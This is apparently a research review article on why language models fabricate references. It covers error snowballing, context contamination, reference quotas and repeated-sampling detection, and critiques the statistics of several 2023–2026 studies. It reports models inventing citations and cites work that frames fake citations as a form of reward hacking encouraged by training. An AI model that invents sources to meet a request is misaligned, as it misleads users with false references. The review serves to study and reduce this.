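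The opinion also cites at least five decisions that don't exist as cited. One is Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines, supposedly a 2008 appeals court decision in volume 516 of the *Federal Reporter*. A real Supreme Court case from 1996 has that name and appears in volume 516 of a different series, so this looks like a chimeric reference. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* adds that other decisions the opinion cites are real but don't support what it says about them.

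Court opinions cite precedents, so writing a fake opinion gave ChatGPT several more opportunities to invent cases. One fabrication could plausibly lead to others this way. But the fabrications could also share a cause in the opinion's subject, which is how a bankruptcy affects the time limit for suing an airline. If few real cases address that question, ChatGPT might have invented precedents for it even without writing the fake opinion.

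### Does commitment affect unrelated references?

Asking a model separately about a false claim it made shows whether it could have avoided that claim in another context. GPT-4's denial that 13 is a factor of 9677 suggests that its first answer led it to give a false explanation, but not that it would do worse on the next number. The three-part questions came closest to testing this, but Zhang and colleagues counted errors per question, not per part, so their results don't show whether an error on the first number made an error on the second more likely.

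A list of references also has more correct continuations after an error than an explanation does. Once a model has written that a prime number isn't prime, it can't explain why without saying something false. But if it invents the third reference in a list, the fourth can still be any real paper on the topic.

Many fabricated references are probably also a different kind of error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that a model makes even though it can answer correctly elsewhere from inventions that fill a gap in its knowledge. The false factors are mostly the first kind. References to obscure papers are more likely to be the second kind, and the thirteen models that Xu and colleagues asked to judge references did poorly even when they saw one reference at a time.

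Snowballing can still add fabricated references to a document without raising the risk that unrelated ones are fabricated. Suppose a review has ten references and one is invented. If each of the other nine independently has a 20% chance of being fabricated, the expected number of further fabrications is 1.8. If two of the nine are instead presented as follow-ups to the invented study, and are therefore fabricated too, the expected number rises to 2 + 7 × 0.2, or 3.4, although the risk for each of the remaining seven is still 20%.

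## Does one fabrication make the next more likely?

A fabricated reference might also make later references more likely to be fabricated, even if they cite unrelated studies. It becomes part of the model's input, and a model trained to continue text may continue a partly invented list by inventing more references. Researchers have looked for this effect, called context contamination, in factual claims, long sums and conversations, but hardly at all in reference lists.

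### False claims after false claims

The most detailed measurements come from a July 2026 study by Chakrabarti, in which open models wrote long answers to factual prompts. The models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. Claude, with web search, split each answer into single claims and labelled each one supported or unsupported. An unsupported claim is usually false, though Claude can mislabel claims.

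False claims became more common towards the end of an answer. On one set of prompts, the estimated rate rose from 63% at the start to 72% at the end for the smallest Qwen3 model, and from 11% to 28% for the largest.

For the four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, Chakrabarti also calculated the relative risk for consecutive claims. Some topics are so obscure that a model gets everything wrong, which would inflate this number. The main results therefore cover only answers with at least one true and one false claim.

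| Parameters | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Difference | Relative risk, mixed answers | Relative risk, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 1.40 | 1.93 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 1.54 | 2.25 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 1.71 | 2.85 |

In Chakrabarti's models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the risk of an error is about 20 percentage points higher after a false claim than after a true one, regardless of model size. The relative risk still rises with size, because bigger models make fewer errors after true claims. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models snowball faster, but the 8-billion-parameter model is the least likely of the four to make another error after a false claim.

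Restricting the comparison to mixed answers removes the extreme cases, but the remaining answers can still have very different risks. Suppose two thirds of a model's answers are on familiar topics, where each claim has a 10% chance of being false, and one third are on obscure topics, where the chance is 60%. Suppose also that each answer has ten claims and that no claim influences another. In the mixed answers, 47% of the claims that follow a false claim would then be false, compared with 28% of those that follow a true one. The relative risk is about 1.7, almost exactly what Chakrabarti found for the largest of the four models.

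A stronger control would shuffle the claims within each answer and recalculate the relative risk. This would keep the number of false claims in each answer, and so most of the topic's influence, but remove any effect of their order. Suppose an answer has eight claims, and the third, fourth and fifth are false. In the original order, two of the three false claims are followed by another false claim, compared with one of the four true claims that have a claim after them, so the relative risk is 2.7. In random order, the chance that the next claim is false is 2/7 after a false claim and 3/7 after a true one, so the relative risk falls to 0.7. Chakrabarti doesn't report this test, but running it on every answer would show how much of the 1.71 comes from order and how much from differences between answers.

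Even if the relative risk fell after shuffling, one error may not have caused the next, because errors become more common towards the end of an answer, which puts false claims side by side. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in reference lists, where accuracy was highest for the first two references and then dropped sharply.

Neighbouring claims also tend to be about the same thing. If a model invents a prize and adds the year someone won it, the checker may count one invention as two false claims. References in a list are more separate, so the relative risk for them could well be lower.

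### Does the model stay uncertain after an error?

Chakrabarti also looked for a mechanism that could carry an error forward, by comparing each model with a larger one, called the oracle. For any token $x$ that the model might write next, the disagreement between the two is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_{\text{model}}(x) - \log p_{\text{oracle}}(x)$$

A high $\delta$ means the model assigns the token a much higher probability than the oracle does. The variance of $\delta$ over the possible next tokens measures how uneven the disagreement is. Chakrabarti calls this variance decoding risk and argues that a model can't detect it from its own probabilities because it depends on the oracle's.

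Both the decoding risk and the model's uncertainty rose sharply at the first token of the first false claim. The uncertainty fell halfway back in less than one token, while the square root of the decoding risk took between 3.4 and 4.6 tokens to do the same. Chakrabarti's interpretation is that the model has committed to a course and is confident again while its predictions still differ from the oracle's, and that this state leads to further fabrications.

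But four or five tokens is much shorter than the usual gap between claims. In the study's later experiments, the Qwen3 models made about eight claims in 256 tokens, or one every 30 or so. After the peak, the square root of the decoding risk settled at most 9% above its level before the error, while the models' own uncertainty settled 11% to 45% above its level. The uncertainty fell faster but stayed proportionally higher, which makes it doubtful that a hidden disagreement connects one claim to the next.

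A further test used semantic entropy, a way of detecting errors by asking a model the same thing many times. Software groups the sampled answers by meaning, and if a share $p_k$ of them falls into group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The score is zero if all the answers have the same meaning, and it rises as they spread over more groups. A high score suggests that the model is guessing. To score a single claim, Chakrabarti took 25 fresh answers to the same prompt and sorted them by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. On average, the score was 28–34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. There were also nearly four times as many of these follow-on errors as first errors.

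Chakrabarti takes this to mean that the model's own signals weaken once it has committed to an error. A simpler possible explanation is that the fresh answers start from the prompt, so they don't contain the first error, and many won't mention the details that followed from it. If 24 of 25 answers don't mention a claim and one contradicts it, the semantic entropy is 0.17, which is the average for follow-on errors in the 8-billion-parameter model. So the score can be low because most answers omit the claim, even if none supports it.

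### An intervention that consults a stronger model

The study's strongest evidence comes from an experiment that reduced decoding risk while a model was writing. The software detected points where the oracle strongly favoured a token that the model rated too low. Around these points, it shifted the model's probabilities toward tokens with a typical level of disagreement between the two models, and away from tokens where they disagreed unusually strongly in either direction. It kept the average disagreement the same, which was meant to stop the oracle from simply supplying its own answer.

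In six models from three families, this cut the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74%. For Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 35% to 13%. The answers stayed the same length and contained nearly as many claims, so the models weren't just writing less.

These results are for the best of twelve settings, which Chakrabarti picked for each model after seeing the outcomes. Four of the six models had only 20 to 23 answers each, so picking the best setting probably exaggerated the benefit. Some of the benefit is likely to be real, because reducing the decoding risk at the trigger helped in every model. Increasing the risk didn't help in the four models where the experiment could test it.

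It is less clear that the intervention worked by breaking a chain of errors. It triggered 16 to 48 times in each answer of about 256 tokens. Many of those points were probably inside later claims, where the oracle, a stronger model, could prevent errors that would have occurred even without an earlier one. Fixing the average disagreement limits how much knowledge the oracle can add, but the oracle's probabilities still determine which tokens the software suppresses.

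One check would be to intervene from the first token and compare how often this prevents first fabrications and later ones. A first fabrication follows no earlier error, so if the intervention prevented first fabrications as often as later ones, the oracle would probably be adding knowledge.

A narrower version of the experiment changed only the tokens between two consecutive false claims and prevented 21–60% of the second ones. However, Chakrabarti chose answers in which the second claim was false, so any change to the text could only improve the score. In mixed answers, the claim that Qwen3-8B wrote after a false one was true half the time, so rewriting the second claim at random might correct up to half of the errors. The intervention corrected 33–39%. For Qwen3-4B, a random rewrite might correct up to 40%, and the intervention corrected 50–52%. The chosen answers probably had more errors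 than average, so a random rewrite would do somewhat worse than these estimates. The experiment needed a control with random changes to show whether the intervention did better than a random rewrite.

### Planting errors in the context

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by planting the errors themselves, which rules out a difficult topic as a shared cause.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did this with a task that requires no outside knowledge. The prompt gives the model a dictionary in which each word stands for a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model adds the word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models they tested got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

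The models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the conversation went on, which could be due to its length or to the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose.

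Larger models were better at handling a long history but not at handling errors in it. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was fully correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt, because a model that is good at continuing a pattern of correct answers will also be good at continuing a wrong one.

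Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't mention the earlier answers, and the software had removed the reasoning from earlier turns. Hiding older turns from a model that doesn't reason first also helped, but telling models to check their previous total had mixed results.

This is good causal evidence for context contamination, but the task is quite unlike writing references. Each total builds on the one before, so the model has to read its earlier answers, whereas a new reference doesn't depend on the last one. The model may also infer from a history full of wrong sums that the task is something other than addition.

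A single planted error often does little harm. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted an error into a model's reasoning and let the model continue. The error carried through to a wrong answer in 28% of cases. The model corrected it in 27% and reached the right answer without addressing it in the other 45%.

A correct history can also cause errors. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models as controllers, giving them either their own earlier messages or the real controller's. Across all the prompts, the correct history did not significantly improve how closely the models' messages matched the real ones, which was the study's main measure. It mattered mainly with one overly detailed prompt, under which the models gave a bare acknowledgement and then kept repeating it.

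The real controllers' messages also contained wind speeds and altimeter settings. Given these messages, the models started to include such values too, but invented them. A list of real references might have a similar effect. Each entry has authors, a journal and a DOI, so the model may fill in these details for new entries whether or not it has learned them. Comparing lists that start with a fabrication to lists that start with a real reference would miss this effect, because it is present in both.

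Models also copy specific errors. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small tool-using models, which often repeat a command they have just seen fail. When the error message quoted the failed command, so that it appeared twice in the context, the models became about twice as likely to repeat it. Rewording the explanation of what went wrong made almost no difference. The same tendency could lead a model to list an invented co-author on several references, but this would be copying rather than a general loss of accuracy.

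### Conversations that ask for more references

Some studies have counted false references over several turns of a conversation. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming. A separate language model wrote two follow-up questions for each, and the instructions required citations throughout, except in programming. Error rates rose from turn to turn in the three fields that required citations and fell in programming.

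Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models conditioning on their own mistakes, because the same false references reappeared. On research questions, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer appeared again later, depending on the model. Across the seven models they list, 137 of 1,860 did, or about 7%. These repeats don't show that the models invented new references more often. Some may also be metadata errors, since the checker required a reference's details to match exactly.

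The error rate may also be rising for other reasons. It includes both bad references and real sources that don't support the claim, and the second kind of error was much more common. When GPT-5.2 answered research questions with reasoning but no search, 28% of its claims had a bad reference and 74% had content that the source didn't support.

The follow-up questions also changed during the conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute the improvement in programming to the questions becoming narrower and easier. In law or medicine, a narrower question may be harder, because it asks for details that few sources contain. A follow-up question about something the model invented would be even worse, because it could lead to snowballing. Asking the same follow-up questions after a corrected first answer would show how much the earlier errors matter.

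Keeping the request the same avoids some of these difficulties. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026) had thirteen librarians ask six AI tools for articles on a topic, then ask three more times for "additional" ones. The researchers conclude that the fabrication rate was generally consistent from one request to the next. This would be evidence against context contamination, since the later requests came after more fabrications.

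Their own counts are less uniform. The table shows the fabricated references for one of the two topics, a method of checking that patients understand their instructions when they leave hospital. The sixth tool, OpenEvidence, fabricated none.

| Tool | First request | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20 of 23 | 19 of 25 | 22 of 28 | 21 of 25 |
| Claude | 7 of 15 | 6 of 18 | 8 of 16 | 7 of 18 |
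| Copilot | 0 of 30 | 18 of 35 | 11 of 25 | 15 of 30 |
| Gemini | 3 of 19 | 14 of 29 | 20 of 27 | 20 of 29 |
| Perplexity | 0 of 33 | 2 of 55 | 0 of 37 | 1 of 39 |

ChatGPT and Claude fabricated references at a steady rate, but Copilot and Gemini fabricated far more after the first request. For the five tools together, the rate rose from 25% to 45%.

Claude's results are the best evidence here against a strong effect. About half of its first references were fabricated, so the rate could have risen a lot, but it didn't. ChatGPT started at 87%, so its rate had little room to rise.

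Copilot's results don't support contamination either, despite the jump in the second round. None of its 30 references in the first round was fabricated, so the first fabrication in each second-round answer must have had another cause. Copilot may have run out of real papers it could produce, or used search results for the first request and its training for the second. The numbers are small, and the librarians collected them in August and September 2024 with models that are long out of date.

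### Planting fabricated references

No published study appears to have planted fabricated references in a list and measured whether the next one a model writes is real. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) come closest in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*. They showed seven models true and false claims with a real citation, a fabricated one or none, and counted wrong responses.

A fabricated citation beside a true claim raised the error rate by 3 to 22 percentage points, but real citations also raised it in six of the seven models. For GPT 5.4 mini, the increase was 20 points with fabricated citations and 16 with real ones, so most of the effect came from having any citation. Fabricated citations beside false claims made three of the models more accurate. An earlier paper, *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026), found that false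 citations beside false claims increased errors in three models, but it had no real citations for comparison.

These experiments measure how a citation affects a model's response to a claim. To find out how a fabricated reference affects the next reference, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Choose several hundred research topics and have a model write reference lists on each from memory, several times over. Check every reference by hand. This produces a stock of the model's own fabrications.
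2. For each topic, build the start of a new list. The first four references are the same real works in every version. The fifth is a real work in one version and a fabrication in the other.
3. Put the list into the model's own reply, as if the model had written it, and let the model add five more references without search.
4. Have people check whether each new reference exists, without telling them which version it came from.

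The fabrications should come from the same model because artificial errors can be a poor substitute. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct artificial errors, but the skill transferred poorly to the models' own mistakes. *CiteAudit* contains 2,500 false references made by altering real ones. They would be convenient for a first trial, but many differ from a real reference in only one field.

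Choosing the real fifth reference is harder. If it is one of the few papers on the topic that the model can cite correctly, the model can't list it again, and its next reference becomes more difficult. A fabrication doesn't use up a real paper, so the comparison could make fabrications look harmless, or even helpful. The real reference should therefore be one that the model never produced in the first step.

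However, the model may have trouble distinguishing a fabrication from an obscure real paper. Models did badly when Xu and colleagues asked them to tell real references from invalid ones. A fabrication can make the next reference worse than a real paper would only if the model responds to the two differently. A convincing title by plausible authors may therefore have little effect, while an entry by "Firstname Lastname" could start a run of similar entries. The experiment should include both kinds of fabrication.

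The sample size depends on how small an effect the researchers want to find. If 30% of references are fabricated after a real one, researchers need about 350 lists of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% after a fabricated one. Detecting a rise to 33% would take about 3,800 of each. That is a lot of checking, but an effect that small could explain very little of the clustering.

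A third version could leave out the fifth reference. Comparing it with the version containing a fabrication would show whether deleting a false reference before asking for more makes the next ones more reliable. A fourth version could start with five fabrications, since one in five may be too few to show an effect. In the running-total task, the models got worse as the share of errors grew.

The researchers should also run each version with and without reasoning. Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors, but their models could recalculate each step from numbers in the prompt. Reasoning may help less when a model writes references from memory, because the prompt doesn't contain the information it needs to work them out.

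## Does demanding a set number of references cause fabrication?

Asking a model for 30 references sets a quota, and so does asking for a type of article in which readers expect a long reference list. The simplest explanation of how a quota could cause fabrication is that the model lists the real works it has learned about and, when those run out, makes up the rest.

Suppose a model can recall 12 suitable works on a topic. If a user requests 10 references, the model fabricates none. If the user requests 20, the model lists its 12 and invents 8, a fabrication rate of 40%. If the user requests 30, it invents 18, or 60%. If the model can recall $k$ works and the quota is $n$, the rate is $1 - k/n$ whenever $n$ is larger than $k$.

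The fabrications would all be at the end of the list. In the list of 20, every fabrication except the last is immediately followed by another, but only one of the 12 real references is immediately followed by a fabrication. The relative risk is 12, even though no fabrication has influenced another. If models behave this way, a quota could produce very strong clustering by itself.

### Lists of 10, 20 and 30

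Xu and colleagues tested quotas directly in their benchmark of 13 models across 40 fields of computer science. Each prompt named a field and an example paper, and asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 related references. It also told the model to output nothing else, including apologies, which ruled out any statement that the model had run out of real papers.

The number of references requested made almost no difference on average. The models fabricated 53.3% of references in lists of 10, 53.1% in lists of 20 and 53.7% in lists of 30. Eight of the 13 models had a lower rate at 30 than at 10. GPT-5 was the main exception, with rates of 44%, 60% and 57%, but running out of real references it knew can't explain the slight fall between 20 and 30.

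The average number of real references rose with the length of the list, from 4.7 in a list of 10 to 9.4 in a list of 20 and 13.9 in a list of 30. If the models had already listed everything they knew in the shortest lists, the number would have stayed at 4.7, and the fabrication rate would have risen to 77% for lists of 20 and 84% for lists of 30. DeepSeek, the most accurate model, fabricated about 1.5 references in each list of 10, although it clearly hadn't run out of real ones, since it produced about 26 when the quota was 30.

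This is good evidence that exhaustion was not the main cause of fabrication in that benchmark, but the requests were broad. A field such as computer vision has far more than 30 famous papers. The software also checked only whether a title existed, so a model could fill a long list with well-known papers that had little to do with the example. The quota could matter more on a narrow topic, where a model knows only a handful of papers.

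### Why the rate can stay flat

The exhaustion account assumes that a model lists the real papers it can reproduce before inventing any. But a language model has no step that puts real papers first, so this order isn't guaranteed. It generates one likely title after another, and an invented title that matches the request exactly may be more likely than the title of a real paper that matches it loosely.

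Suppose the model with 12 known works alternates between real references and inventions. A list of 10 then has five fabrications and a list of 20 has ten, so the rate is 50% for both. The model uses its last known work as the 23rd reference, and every later one is fabricated. A list of 30 therefore has 18 fabrications, the same number as if the model had listed the real references first.

A model may also be able to cite many real works on some topics and hardly any on others. Suppose it can cite more than 30 on half of its topics and none on the other half, and it fabricates references only when it has no real ones left. Half of its references will then be fabricated at any quota up to 30, because every reference on the second half of its topics will be fabricated.

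| Quota | Known works first | Known works alternate with inventions | Half the topics known well, half not at all | Average of 13 models, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 53.3% |
| 20 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 53.1% |
| 30 | 60% | 60% | 50% | 53.7% |

Both alternatives fit the averages much better than the simple account does, but they differ in how the fabrications cluster. Alternation spreads fabrications through every list, at least until the real works run out. The mixture of topics puts them all in half of the lists, where the topic is their shared cause.

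Knowing where fabrications fall within a list would help to separate these accounts. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy dropped after the first two references, which suggests that models tend to start with works they have learned well. But their strongest model got about six titles right in each list of fifteen. At least four of those must have come after the first two references, so the model didn't use up the real papers it could cite before it started inventing others.

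Other results look more like models running out of real references. ChatGPT-5's fabrications on cardiology topics came late, and Copilot's and Gemini's fabrication rates jumped when librarians asked for more articles. These were small tests on a few narrow topics, where a model would run out soonest.

One could also compare the first ten references in a list of 30 with a complete list of 10 on the same topic. If exhaustion is the cause, the two sets should be equally reliable, and only the later references in the longer list should be worse. If the first ten were worse in the longer list, the quota would have to affect how the model chooses references from the start.

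### Longer answers about one person

The most careful test of exhaustion concerns facts rather than references. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, each 100 to 500 words long. Software split each biography into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia and then, if necessary, Google. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in those of about 500 words.

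The researchers tested three possible causes:

- **Earlier errors.** They changed facts in the first sentence, such as a date of birth, and let the model continue. This cut the accuracy of the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before, at 91.2% compared with 90.8%.
- **Length of the preceding text.** They asked for 200 words on a person's career after a section on another part of the person's life. Lengthening the earlier section from about 100 words to more than 400 changed the accuracy of the career section by 0.3 percentage points at most.
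- **Exhaustion.** They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 400 words divided equally between two parts. Covering two parts raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 points, depending on the pair.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that exhaustion is the main cause of the decline. The first two tests are convincing for this model and task, and the first is also evidence that one error does not strongly affect the next. But a slightly wrong birthday is a mild error, and an entirely invented career might have a larger effect.

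The third test supports gradual exhaustion. In the sections on early life and career, accuracy was 88.3% at 200 words each and 86.0% at 400 words each. If the first half of a 400-word section is as accurate as a 200-word section, and contains as many facts as the second half, the second half must be about 83.8% accurate. The model evidently has fewer reliable facts left by then, but it still has many.

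The overall decline also levels off early. If longer biographies start much like shorter ones and have the same density of facts, accuracy is 94.5% in the first 100 words, 89.9% in the next 100, and 89.4% in the remaining 300. The opening usually covers basic facts such as a person's nationality and profession. Reference lists may have a similar pattern, with one or two famous papers at the top and a fairly steady error rate after that.

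### Research agents that cite more

Deep research agents usually have no explicit reference quota, but people expect their reports to have many sources. The two agents that Rao and colleagues tested had a higher combined rate of fabricated web addresses than ordinary models with search, and they also cited far more addresses. The comparison covers web addresses, not full references.

| Systems | Links per query | Links that probably never existed |
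|---|---|---|
| Four OpenAI models with search | 3–4 | 5.4–8.8% |
| Two Anthropic models with search | 6–17 | 3.0–3.2% |
| Two Google models with search | 16–24 | 4.6–4.8% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 41 | 3.5% |
| Google's research agent | 113 | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues suggest that producing more citations may make each one less reliable. Google's agent fits that idea, since it gave several times as many links as Google's ordinary models and had nearly three times their error rate. But OpenAI's agent gave at least ten times as many links as OpenAI's ordinary models and fabricated a smaller share of them. Among the eight ordinary models, the four that gave the fewest links had the highest error rates, but all four came from OpenAI, so the cause could be that company's search system.

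Results on a second set of questions were equally mixed. GPT-5.1 averaged 46 links per question, and 8.5% of them didn't load. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 28, but a slightly higher share, 9.4%, didn't load. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 11 and had the lowest failure rate, 4.2%.

These comparisons can't show how the number of references affects fabrication, because the systems differ in many other ways. Exhaustion should also work differently when a model can search, because each new search can supply real sources beyond those in the model's memory. A system that copies only the addresses of pages it has opened could give 100 links without inventing any.

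### A demand for one reference is enough

Models also fabricate references when asked for only one. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* removed one reference from each of 69 passages and asked models to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% contained a fabricated reference, while models declined in only 1.7%. A long list using up the real papers can't explain these fabrications.

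Exhaustion could still apply in a trivial sense if the model had no suitable work to cite, even when asked for only one reference. In 50 of the passages, the reference that the researchers had removed was itself fabricated, so there may be no real paper that fits the passage exactly.

It is harder to establish what models do when no one asks for references. Naser found no formal references in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't ask for them, and concludes that the request to cite causes the fabrication. But the instructions for those answers told the ten models not to cite papers, authors or references. The result shows that the models followed this instruction, but it doesn't show whether they would cite spontaneously without it.

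*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* provides a better comparison. It tested open models on 900 questions about US law, science and medicine, a third of them about works that don't exist. Some prompts contained only the question, and others also asked for at least two academic citations. In models with training beyond text prediction, asking for citations raised the share of answers containing a fabrication from 34% to 74%.

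Asking for a long answer without mentioning citations raised the share only to 45%, so most of the effect came from the demand for citations. The software that checked the citations made many errors, and the measured rise was 25 points before the study corrected some of those errors and 40 points afterward. The effect is still large.

However, part of the rise occurs because the study counts an answer as fabricated if any of its citations is. Suppose half of all references are fabricated, independently of one another and whatever the prompt. An answer with one reference then contains a fabrication 50% of the time, and an answer with two contains at least one 75% of the time. The quota would therefore increase the share of answers counted as fabricated even though each reference was as reliable as before.

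The study partly addresses this by adjusting for the number of citations. Its main measure was an odds ratio for how much more the request affected these models than base models, where 1 would mean no difference. In the version with fifteen models, the adjustment reduced this ratio from 6.75 to 2.28. The number of citations therefore explains much of the effect, but probably not all of it.

Three of the four base models fabricated less when the prompt asked for citations, probably because they rarely complied. A quota can cause fabrication only in a model that tries to meet it. Later training teaches models to follow instructions, and it may also reward them for guessing.

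### Letting the model stop early

If a quota causes fabrication, permission to fall short should reduce it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* also tested a prompt that told models to say when they weren't certain a source existed. The share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%, and fabrication fell below its rate when models were given only the question. The improvement was greatest for questions about obscure real works, which models are most likely to have gaps in their knowledge about.

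That prompt set no quota, so it doesn't show what happens when a quota conflicts with an instruction to leave out doubtful references. In the main part of Naser's experiment, the prompt asked for at least eight papers but told the models to cite only papers they were confident exist. A model that knew only five papers on a topic couldn't follow both instructions. All ten models still gave references that Naser couldn't confirm, although many of these were probably real papers with metadata errors.

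GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate of unconfirmed references, 11%, and gave about half as many references as most of the other models. Naser suggests that it may have learned to cite only when its confidence is high. But the totals also include a much easier task, in which models chose five papers from a list in the prompt. If GPT-5-mini gave few references from memory, a larger share of its total came from this easier task, which would lower its rate even if it recalled references no more accurately than the other models.

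None of these experiments compares a request for "exactly 20" references with one for "up to 20" on the same topics. Researchers could first estimate how many real works a model can cite on each topic by prompting it many times and counting the distinct real works in its answers. If that number is 12, the exhaustion account predicts that "up to 20" will produce about 12 real references and no fabrications. If the model stops at 12 but half of them are invented, removing the quota has shortened the list without preventing fabrication.

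## Can repeated sampling expose a cluster of fabrications?

A self-consistency check generates an answer several times and treats disagreement between the samples as a sign of error. A model that has learned who wrote a paper should name the same people every time. If it is guessing, its answer will probably vary with the random draw. The check only works if the sampling is random, because software that always picks the most likely token will produce the same guess each time.

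Repeated sampling needs no database, and running it on every reference in a list can reveal several fabrications at once. But the results depend heavily on what else is in the model's input during sampling.

### Asking who wrote it

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tried this on references in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics and searched for the exact titles in Bing. Of GPT-4's titles, 46.8% matched nothing. Their check had three steps:

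1. In three separate sessions, give the model the title and ask who wrote the work.
2. Ask the same model how much the lists of authors overlap, from 0 to 100%, comparing two at a time.
3. Average the overlaps. A low average suggests that the work doesn't exist.

In one example, the title was "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". One answer listed Mark Braverman and three co-authors, and another listed Ran Gelles and two co-authors, with no names in common.

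GPT-4's scores separated real titles from fabricated ones fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.878. This means a randomly chosen real title would score higher than a randomly chosen fabricated one about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The check did much worse with GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama 2 models.

### Asking whether it exists

A more direct approach is to ask the model whether the reference is real. Agrawal and colleagues asked this ten times per title and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. With the simplest wording, GPT-4 reached 0.887, slightly better than when asked about authors. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking about authors worked better.

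These results seem to conflict with the test by Xu and colleagues, in which thirteen models judged whether references were valid, with an average accuracy of 38%. On average, the models accepted only 15 of the 50 valid references and rejected only 23 of the 50 invalid ones. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the valid references.

The results probably differ partly because the references came from different sources. GPT-4 had produced the real titles in the 2023 test from memory, so it had probably learned something about them. The references in the later test came from published papers, and the models may never have learned them. A model may therefore be more useful for checking its own references than for checking someone else's list. Scoring also matters, because the later test counted each verdict as right or wrong. That counts against a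 model that answers "yes" too often, even if it answers "yes" more often for real titles than for fabricated ones.

### From biographies to references

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) applied repeated sampling to longer texts. They had GPT-3 write 238 short biographies, then 20 more versions of each. ChatGPT judged whether each new version supported each sentence of the original. Sentences that fewer versions supported were more likely to be false.

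The method scored 93 out of a possible 100 at finding false sentences, where chance would give 73. A harder test left out the 32 biographies that were invented throughout, and the task was to find only the completely false sentences in the rest. The method scored 53 on this test, where chance would give 30. It closed about three quarters of the gap between chance and a perfect score in the first test, but only a third in the second. Part of the drop arose because the harder test treated slightly wrong sentences as acceptable. Still, the results suggest that repeated sampling is better at exposing a text that is false throughout than at finding the false parts of a mixed one.

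Reference lists pose an extra difficulty because two lists on the same topic can differ without either containing an error. A new list may leave out a real paper when there are many others to cite. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem with biographies in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. If a model writes the next sentence of a biography several times, one version may be about the person's family and another about their profession.

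Their solution uses software to split the text into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The model answers each question three times, and the software calculates the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. For a reference, the obvious question is who wrote the work with that title. If all four answers name the same authors, the semantic entropy is 0. If one differs from the other three, it is 0.56, and if all four differ, it is 1.39.

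The software also has to determine whether two answers mean the same thing. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it put an exact date and the bare year in different groups, so a correct answer looked uncertain. Author lists could cause the same error if one answer names all six authors and another names only the first, followed by "et al."

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an area under the curve of 0.790. The questions covered trivia, life sciences and arithmetic, not references. Most of the computation goes into generating the samples, ten per question in these tests. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to estimate semantic entropy with 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

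### References that come back

A simpler check is to request a whole list several times and keep only the references that recur. Naser ran each prompt three times on ten models and compared how often each title appeared with whether it matched a database record. The last column of the table below is a rough correction, explained afterward.

| Where the reference appeared | Confirmed as real | Real if near-matches count |
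|---|---|---|
| One of three runs | 28.6% | About 70% |
| Two or three runs | 88.9% | About 95% |
| One model only | 16.5% | About 65% |
| Two models | 87.4% | About 95% |
| Three or more models | 95.6% | About 98% |

The confirmed figures overstate how good a test recurrence is. Of the unconfirmed references, 58% are near-matches that Naser rates as probably real. Another model searched the web for a sample of 75 such near-matches and found that 71 were real. The last column assumes that all near-matches are real and that they make up the same share of the unconfirmed references in every row. Recurring references are still more reliable, but most of those that appear only once may be real too.

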